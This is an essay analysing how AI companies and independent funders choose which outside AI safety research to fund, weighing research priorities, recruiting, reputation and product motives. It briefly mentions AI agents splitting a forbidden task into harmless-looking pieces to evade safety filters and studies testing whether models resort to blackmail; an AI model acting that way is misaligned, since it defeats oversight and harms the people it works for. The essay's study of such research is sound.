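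Independent funders are also willing to fund efforts to restrict AI. Jaan Tallinn supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists speed limits, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches among his priorities. Coefficient Giving has a separate call for work on AI governance. No company has asked outsiders to design a speed limit that would apply to it. The closest any company program comes is OpenAI's policy grant for defining warning signs that an AI is improving itself out of control, which might eventually lead to restrictions.

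### What companies fund and independents leave alone

Companies also fund some work that independent funders don't, though this list is shorter. Schmidt Sciences refuses to fund model safeguards such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic had a fellow develop a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks and used the result in its own safeguards. Thinking Machines Lab and the AI Safety Fund have both asked for safeguards that survive when users modify a downloadable model. None of the three independent calls mentions this kind of safeguard.

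Companies and independent funders both appear to support testing AI models for weapons risks. The company-backed AI Safety Fund gave grants to SecureBio and Nemesys, but SecureBio also has independent donors, and Open Philanthropy opened a separate call for better capability evaluations around the same time as its main call.

The evidence is less clear for research on the quality of human feedback. Shallow Review, a catalogue of AI safety research, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta among the funders of work on making people's ratings of models more reliable. It lists Coefficient Giving as a funder of research on emergent misalignment. This fits the idea that companies prefer research that improves their products, but the catalogue doesn't separate grants to outsiders from research by a company's own staff. An earlier Open Philanthropy program, worth $15.7 million in total,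 also included grants for better use of human feedback, so independent funders have supported this subject too.

Independent funders often choose topics because companies and others neglect them, so differences between their choices and the companies' don't necessarily show disagreement. When the Alignment Project began, UK AISI said it had deliberately focused on areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". AISI's Challenge Fund asks for research that wouldn't happen without the grant.

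Suppose everyone agrees that the most urgent project in the field is a test for dangerous biology knowledge. The test costs $10 million, and companies have already put up $9 million. A sensible philanthropy would give at most $1 million and spend the rest of its budget elsewhere. Someone comparing the two budgets would conclude that the philanthropy cares much less about biology than the companies do, even though they agree completely. Independent funders may likewise favor theory partly because the companies don't.

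### Shared money and shared people

The two groups also overlap more than the table suggests. Eric Schmidt helped pay for OpenAI's Fast Grants. Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic both contribute to the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, and Tallinn also donates to the AI Safety Fund. The recipients overlap too. FAR.AI won a grant from the AI Safety Fund but raised most of its money from philanthropies. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters.

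Some of the independent funders' money is tied to Anthropic's success. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and the other investors included Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune is the main source of Coefficient Giving's funds. These funders are independent in the strict sense that they don't develop or sell models. But Anthropic thinks its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, and by that standard a donor with a stake in a frontier company is not entirely independent. Nothing in the grants themselves suggests that these investments influenced them. Resolution describes its work as an attempt to catch up with the frontier companies.

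The same researchers also advise both sides. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists seven expert advisers for the Alignment Project, including Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The list also includes Sydney Levine, a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind, with a note that her role was still to be confirmed. AISI's *Our priority research areas* refers applicants who want more ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood.

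These connections help explain why other funders still support some of OpenAI's 2023 topics. Schmidt Sciences now asks when "weaker supervisors" can train stronger systems, which is the weak-to-strong problem almost word for word. Its interpretability program seeks ways to detect deception by AI models, much like the lie detector OpenAI proposed. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page, which covers awards from $12 million of Open Philanthropy's money, lists a project by Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley. He is using weak-to-strong generalization to explain the decisions of superhuman AI in games like chess and Go.

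When a company and a philanthropy name the same topic, one group of experts may have chosen it and then advised, funded or inspired the other, rather than both reaching the same conclusion separately.

### Do the dates explain the differences?

The programs in the table span almost three years, during which AI changed a great deal. OpenAI's Fast Grants and the Alignment Project cover the same areas except for agents, and the spread of agents since 2023 probably explains that difference. OpenAI's priorities for outside researchers in 2023 were close to those a government institute chose in 2025.

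OpenAI's 2026 fellowship looks very different from the independents' calls, and timing can't explain the difference. Schmidt Sciences held its first webinar for applicants on March 11, 2026, and accepted proposals until May 17. OpenAI took fellowship applications within the same period. Both sponsors were looking at the same technology and could recruit many of the same people. Schmidt Sciences made the oversight of superhuman AI part of one of its three aims, while OpenAI didn't mention it.

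OpenAI was still funding some of that research through its gift to the Alignment Project. The difference is between the research OpenAI chose to supervise itself and the research independent funders chose that same spring.

### The multi-agent call

The multi-agent call that Google DeepMind announced in June 2026 brings the company together with several independent funders: Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supports the call. Each sponsor's share of the funding doesn't seem to be public.

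Their concern is that agents that are safe one at a time may not be safe together. A group of agents could, for instance, split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces so that no single agent's safety filter notices anything wrong. The sponsors asked for work in four areas:

- realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces
- the science of how groups of agents behave and fail
- stronger systems for agents to prove their identity, build a reputation and make binding commitments
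- ways to monitor and control large numbers of agents already in use

The subject suits Google, which builds agents that will need to deal safely with other companies' agents. But Google DeepMind didn't impose it on the others. The full text lists three papers as inspiration, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Schmidt Sciences had already included agent collusion and systems for proving agents' identity in its own 2026 agenda.

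Google DeepMind and its partners set funding terms that are closer to a philanthropy's than a company's. They ask applicants why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem they have chosen. They won't fund product development or any project whose main result is a more capable agent, even if it includes a safety analysis. Google would probably benefit from better agents, so it gives something up by accepting this rule.

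Other exclusions are easier to connect to a company's interests. The sponsors ruled out work on power concentration, meaning inequality in who gets to use capable agents, as a separate subject. They also preferred strengthening existing systems to replacing them, arguing that established ones are hard to displace. One of their examples is A2A, a protocol Google introduced in 2025 for communication between agents. A researcher who wanted to build a safer rival to A2A would find it harder to get funding than one who wanted to improve it.

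I don't think this is strong evidence of Google's influence, because the practical argument is a good one.

A safer protocol offers no protection unless someone adopts it. Google has also invited outsiders to attack its own protocol, and according to the call, such protocols tend to put usefulness ahead of security.

The awards could show more about how the sponsors' choices differ than the call for proposals does. The sponsors consider applications jointly, but one or more of them fund each project and may attach their own conditions. Google DeepMind expected to announce the winners in autumn 2026. If the partners also publish which sponsors funded which projects, outsiders will be able to compare what a company and several independent funders chose from the same proposals at the same time.

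If Google funded mostly tests of agent protocols while Schmidt Sciences funded mostly theories of group behavior, neither the applicants nor the dates could explain that difference, though they can explain most of the differences in the table. A list of winners would be much less useful if it didn't identify each project's funder.

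## Do the programs reflect research priorities, or hiring, reputation and products?

A company can have several reasons to fund a project. If Google DeepMind pays for a test of agent protocols, it may think the problem is important, want to get to know the researcher, or plan to sell agents that use those protocols. Even a complete list of winners and their funders wouldn't show which of these reasons applied.

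Five explanations cover most of the possibilities, and each predicts a slightly different kind of program.

| The company... | Topics | Eligibility | Money | Timing | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| values the topic | Much the same as its own research | Anyone who can do the work | Enough to finish serious projects | Follows research developments | Lasts until someone solves the problem or the approach fails |
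| wants work its staff leave undone | Ones its staff rarely study | People with skills it lacks | Cash, with freedom to use it | When a gap becomes obvious | Ends if staff take over the topic |
| seeks recruits | Ones that need the same skills as its jobs | People it could hire | Stipends and mentoring | Regular cohorts | Lasts while it is hiring |
| seeks a better reputation | Whatever worries the public | Broad, or aimed at prestigious names | A large headline sum that costs it little | Soon after criticism | Fades when attention moves on |
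| promotes its product | Ones that improve its models or attract users | Likely customers | Credits for its own services | Around product launches | Lasts while it sells the product |

A company can have all five motives at once, and some of them would lead to the same choices. For example, a company that cares about interpretability and one that is hiring interpretability researchers would both offer interpretability projects. The most useful evidence comes from choices that only one motive would explain.

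### What the companies study themselves

A company probably values a topic if it pays outsiders to do the same research on it as its own staff. Funding for research its staff rarely do may be meant to fill a gap.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They checked the companies' websites and searched an online archive for papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They found 80 papers and sorted each into the best-fitting of 11 categories, mostly based on its title and abstract.

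| Category | Papers | Company programs that have asked outsiders for it |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback, including scalable oversight | 31 | OpenAI's Fast Grants, Anthropic's fellowship |
| Interpretability | 19 | OpenAI's Fast Grants, Anthropic's fellowship |
| Robustness | 10 | OpenAI's Fast Grants and fellowship, Anthropic's fellowship |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | OpenAI's Fast Grants and fellowship, AI Safety Fund |
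| Power-seeking | 3 | None by name |
| Honesty | 3 | OpenAI's Fast Grants |
| Safety by design | 2 | None by name |
| Unlearning | 2 | AI Safety Fund |
| Model organisms | 1 | Anthropic's fellowship |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Google DeepMind's 2026 call |
| AI control | 0 | Anthropic's fellowship |

The two largest categories account for 50 of the 80 papers, and OpenAI emphasized both in its Fast Grants call. It mostly asked for more of what the leading companies were already doing, which suggests that it valued those topics. But the counts combine three companies, and Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, so OpenAI's own staff may have done fairly little of that work.

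Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations, or make its models more useful. They predicted that companies would keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design (developing new kinds of AI that are safer from the start). Research on model organisms could even hurt a company. The public might be alarmed to learn that it had trained a deceptive model on purpose, and a court might conclude that it knew its products could be dangerous.

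Companies have since helped pay for outside work in all three areas. Anthropic made model organisms a fellowship topic in 2024, and Google DeepMind and its partners invited multi-agent research in 2026. The Alignment Project, which Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI help fund, supports LawZero's alternative to ordinary AI agents. This is fairly good evidence that companies sometimes pay outsiders for work that their commercial incentives discourage.

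Multi-agent safety is the weakest of the three examples. The count of zero is misleading because DeepMind already had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems and had published tests of how AI agents cooperate. Delaney and colleagues' search missed these papers, partly because of its rules about first authors and titles. Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind also sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which later partnered on the 2026 call. Google DeepMind was probably extending an existing interest rather than filling a gap.

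#### Newer counts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, includes a newer count of company papers relevant to extreme risks.

| Year | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| January–May 2026 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 28 |

Anthropic's paper count nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, which fits its claim that fellows work on the company's own priorities. Some of the growth may come from fellows, since Anthropic publishes some of their papers itself. OpenAI's count peaked in 2024, the year it dissolved the Superalignment team. Papers come out months after the work starts, so these counts lag behind changes in a company's priorities.

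Anthropic looks worse when measured by the share of its publications that are about safety. In *How much of AI labs research is safety*, Finke used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by title. Safety's share of Anthropic's posts fell steeply over time, while OpenAI's rose. This is consistent with the earlier finding if Anthropic's safety research has grown but its other publications have grown faster.

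But Finke's data left out posts that appear only on Anthropic's separate alignment blog, including the fellows' work on subliminal learning. A commenter raised the more basic problem that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Outsiders can't count that unpublished research, so they can't calculate what share of a company's work is about safety.

#### Problems with products people already use

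*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six American universities. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to identify 1,178 about safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only about 4% of their generative AI papers mentioned high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

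Universities reached only 6%, so the 4% is weak evidence against companies in particular. Both figures come from keyword searches, which miss papers that use other words. Still, after dividing credit for shared papers, Strauss and colleagues found the equivalent of only six company papers on behavioral problems such as flattery and persuasion. They found no papers from companies or universities on addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them.

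OpenAI's mental health grants, announced at the end of 2025, invited research close to that gap. The company may have wanted outsiders to do work its staff had neglected, and it asked for applicants with mental health experience, which most AI researchers lack. But a company worried about its reputation or about losing in court would have chosen the same topic, and the Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI, Google and others over users' suicides.

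#### Changes in the whole field

A company's topics can also change because the whole field has changed. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability and related attempts to understand models fell from 56% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. Research on attacking, defending or restricting models rose from 18% to 60%. Few safety papers appeared in the earliest years, so those shares may be unreliable, but the shift is large.

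OpenAI made a similar shift between 2023 and 2026, dropping interpretability from its list of topics and adding misuse. Some of that shift probably reflects what researchers everywhere were doing after chatbots became popular. OpenAI's $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project, a fund that supports a lot of theory, is harder to explain this way. Agent foundations, the most theoretical group of topics in *Whose Safety?*, fell from 18% of papers to under 1%. OpenAI was therefore paying for a kind of research that had become unfashionable, which fits its argument for "uncorrelated" work.

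### Recruits

Anthropic is fairly open about using its fellowship to recruit. In advertising the May and July 2026 cohorts, it said it was looking for people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". A sponsor that only wanted the research wouldn't need to ask whether applicants were interested in a job. Anthropic promised no jobs but said that a fellow who performed well might be a good fit for the company. Over 35% of past fellows have joined.

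Hiring through the fellowship is expensive. At about $127,000 per fellow and a hiring rate of 35%, Anthropic spends roughly $363,000 for each person it hires, about as much as the lowest yearly pay in its residency. But it also gets months of research from every fellow, including those it doesn't hire, so the fellowship makes more sense as a combination of research and recruiting than as either one alone.

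Some of the rules don't suit a company that only wants recruits. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, which shuts out many people it could otherwise hire. Fellows also mainly use public APIs and models that anyone can download, so mentors see less of how fellows would work with the company's internal tools.

Recruiting explains the other programs less well. OpenAI says its fellowship will "develop the next generation of talent", but doesn't mention jobs at the company in the announcement. A professor who wins a Fast Grant might eventually take a job at OpenAI, but a grant is an expensive way to recruit someone. A gift to a British government fund is even less likely to be meant for recruiting.

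A company that hires people to work on safety presumably wants the work done, so recruiting is consistent with its research priorities. But if many of the best newcomers join frontier AI companies, universities and outside evaluators have fewer people who can check those companies' claims.

### What a small share of revenue shows

According to a November 2026 report in The Next Web, OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its gift to the Alignment Project works out as:

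$7.5 million / $10 billion = 0.00075 = 0.075%

OpenAI takes in that much in about an hour and 40 minutes. For a household earning $100,000 a year, the same share of three months' income would be about $19.

OpenAI's revenue was lower in February, when it made the gift, but even if quarterly revenue had been one-third as large, the gift would have been only about 0.2% of it. OpenAI also isn't profitable, so the money didn't come from spare profits. But $7.5 million is less than 0.1% of the company's $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss in the third quarter.

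The gift is therefore a weak signal of how highly OpenAI values alignment research.

OpenAI's £5.6 million gift is worth the same to researchers whether it is 0.075% of the company's quarterly revenue or half. Its value depends on what the money buys and whether somebody else would have paid. At the Alignment Project's average of £450,000 per award, it would cover about 12 projects. UK AISI also turned down 41 shortlisted applicants, so other good projects probably still lacked money.

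Conversely, a poor foundation might show real commitment by spending half its budget on a project that the field learns nothing from.

### Reputation

Companies get some public credit for these programs. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index includes support for external safety research as one of its 37 indicators. The indicator covers mentoring, grants and model access. The institute found no mentoring or grant program for outside safety research at Meta.

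The reputational reward for these programs seems small. Anthropic and OpenAI have more outside programs than most of their competitors, but both got a D+ in existential safety, the part of the index that includes this indicator. The index's entry for OpenAI mentions the Alignment Project gift, API credits and mentoring through MATS, but leaves out the Safety Fellowship, which OpenAI announced two months before the index stopped collecting evidence. The index also credits Google DeepMind with a research fund of $5 million to $15 million a year, citing only a third-party website. If graders can miss a real program and rely on weak evidence for another, a company's reputation may depend less on its spending than one would hope.

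The outcome of the Fast Grants is mixed evidence. OpenAI apparently paid winners after press coverage faded and the responsible team was gone, which a company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to do. But if OpenAI had still strongly valued the topics, it would probably have held a second round.

#### The fellowship's announcement

Critics attribute OpenAI's Safety Fellowship to a concern for reputation more readily than any other program, because of its timing. OpenAI posted the announcement on social media at 12:12 p.m. on April 6, 2026, according to The Next Web. Hours earlier, The New Yorker had published an investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz.

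They reported that OpenAI had dissolved both the Superalignment team and a team that studied readiness for human-level AI, and that the company's tax filings no longer listed safety among its most significant activities. When they asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of catastrophes as serious as human extinction, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

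On social media, Farrow drew attention to the timing of the announcement. Critics could reasonably see it as an attempt to give journalists a better story about OpenAI and safety. The Next Web pointed out that the fellowship directs outsiders to safety questions "at arm's length" and doesn't rebuild the teams OpenAI dissolved.

The two events may have fallen on the same day by coincidence. OpenAI had already set the fellowship's start and end dates, opened an application form, and arranged desks and an email address for questions at Constellation. This would be hard to do in a morning. OpenAI had also been trying some version of the arrangement there since January. Waters describes the fellowship as part of a wider trend of AI developers paying for outside research, and Anthropic's similar program was already more than a year old.

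The preparation makes it very unlikely that OpenAI invented the fellowship in response to the article. But the reporters had contacted OpenAI before publication, so the company knew an investigation was coming and could have moved a finished announcement forward or held it back. Only internal messages or a launch schedule could show whether it did.

OpenAI almost certainly chose the fellowship's topics, length and terms well before April 6, so a decision to publish that day would reflect its press office's choices and reveal very little about its research priorities. Criticism may also have shaped the program from the beginning, which would matter more. People had been attacking OpenAI's safety record since at least May 2024, so it had plenty of time to design a fellowship partly as a response.

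### Products

Product needs best explain the programs that award credits. For instance, recipients can spend Thinking Machines Lab's grants only on its own service. Anthropic may also train its models on what scientists send and receive when they use its science credits.

The original topics of Anthropic's fellowship are harder to explain this way. Delaney and colleagues expected research on human feedback to make models much more useful, but saw little such benefit from research on model organisms or AI control. Anthropic offered both topics to its fellows from the start, along with AI welfare, which could easily complicate its business. The reinforcement learning projects it added in 2026 fit the product explanation much better.

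Google DeepMind's multi-agent call excluded projects that mainly make agents more capable, so it doesn't look like cheap product development. But safer interactions between agents would still help Google sell agents.

A commercial motive may be easier to see in what companies withhold. Companies have records of how customers use their models and what goes wrong, but the credit programs only let researchers send prompts and read the answers. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have a financial reason to keep such records private, since evidence of bias, privacy leaks or manipulation could lead to lawsuits. They propose giving approved academics limited samples, giving accredited auditors deeper access, and legally protecting both companies and researchers.

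Privacy is also a good reason to keep these records from outside researchers, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. But a company could remove names, limit samples or let researchers run their analyses without taking the data away. If none of the external programs offers any of these options, privacy probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Does industry money change research?

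Suppose a company has excellent motives. Its money could still affect what researchers study and what they conclude.

The best evidence on industry sponsorship comes from health research. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies and found that corporate sponsors tend to favor research on things they can sell. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) examined drug and medical device studies. Those with industry sponsors were about 1.3 times as likely to reach conclusions that favored the sponsor, and standard checks of a study's quality didn't explain the difference.

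Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) asked in *The Grey Hoodie Project* whether technology companies might have a similar influence. They examined 267 computer science professors at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and the University of Toronto, and could determine the funding history of 149. Of these, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards from large technology companies, a category that included OpenAI. Among the 33 professors with known funding histories who had published on AI ethics, 19 (58%) had received such funding. Including funding received as a student and past employment by a technology company raised that number to 32.

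These numbers measure contact with companies and can't show whether it changed anyone's work. They also don't suggest that companies sought out ethics researchers in particular, because 48 of the 83 AI professors in the same data, also 58%, had direct company funding. The professors worked at four elite universities, and those whose funding is unknown may well differ from those whose funding is known.

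#### The comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla compare this funding with that of the American tobacco industry, which set up a research council in 1954 as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer began to hurt sales. By 1986, the council said it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Some of the research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. The council's leaders rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and looked for other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. In a 1990 trial, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

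Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents. Abdalla and Abdalla have no comparable evidence about technology companies and say they can't prove intent. They argue that money can affect research regardless of intent, because academics who need grants will propose what funders seem to like. They also acknowledge that technology companies, unlike tobacco companies, have probably done more good than harm.

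Unlike the tobacco council, which steered researchers away from its sponsors' product, AI companies often ask outsiders to look for dangers in their own. Anthropic's fellows tested whether leading models would resort to blackmail, and the AI Safety Fund paid for tests of whether models could help someone make a biological weapon.

When the tobacco council couldn't blame cancer on something other than smoking, it paid for basic cancer research unrelated to smoking. Strauss and colleagues think AI companies similarly prefer to study hypothetical future dangers rather than harms from products already on sale. Their criticism applies better to OpenAI's Fast Grants than to its recent calls for research on mental health, children and cybersecurity. I also think they underrate the case for studying future systems, because companies need to fund research on preventing a catastrophe before it happens.

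### Do the safeguards work?

The programs' two main safeguards are publishing results and letting outsiders choose the projects. Publishing makes it harder for a sponsor to hide bad news, but it doesn't get unfunded questions studied, even when grantees publish thousands of papers, as the tobacco council's did. Letting outsiders choose the projects can help fill those gaps if they have real power to choose.

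The tobacco council had a board of distinguished scientists, but lawyers usually controlled the funding. Technology companies have also invited outsiders into organizations where the outsiders had little influence. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped found the Partnership on AI in 2016 to study how AI affects society. Access Now, a human rights group, later left because it saw no sign that the partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes.

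The Alignment Project does better on this test than any other fund the companies support, because UK AISI selects the projects. It gave LawZero a grant to work on an alternative to the agents that companies sell, which is modest evidence that the arrangement works.

The AI Safety Fund lost some of its protection from company influence when the Frontier Model Forum took over from the Meridian Institute. This happened during the second round, so it's impossible to compare a full set of grant choices made under each organization.

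Anthropic and OpenAI both want results from their fellows, but that doesn't guarantee that unwelcome findings will be published. Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published something. The rest may have had projects that failed, or may still be writing, but outsiders can't tell whether any of them found something the company preferred to keep quiet.

Encouragingly, companies sometimes tolerate bad news. Anthropic advertises its fellows' blackmail study, and METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models might have crossed a warning threshold. But we can't tell from these examples how often this happens, because a result that a company successfully discouraged wouldn't be public.

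Companies could make this much easier to check by publishing every project's research question when they fund it. People could then count the projects that never reported a result, as they already do with registered drug trials. Hong and colleagues similarly registered the main outcome of their biology trial in advance. Comparing the conclusions of company-funded and independently funded AI safety papers on the same question would also be useful, but nobody seems to have done it.

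Abdalla and Abdalla favor a stricter remedy. They argue that disclosing a conflict of interest only tells readers that it exists, and they would rather end or severely limit financial ties between companies and academics. For AI safety, that would solve only part of the problem, because a researcher funded entirely by a philanthropy may still need a company's permission to study its best model. Abdalla and Abdalla therefore also want laws requiring companies to open their systems to academics who have no ties to them.
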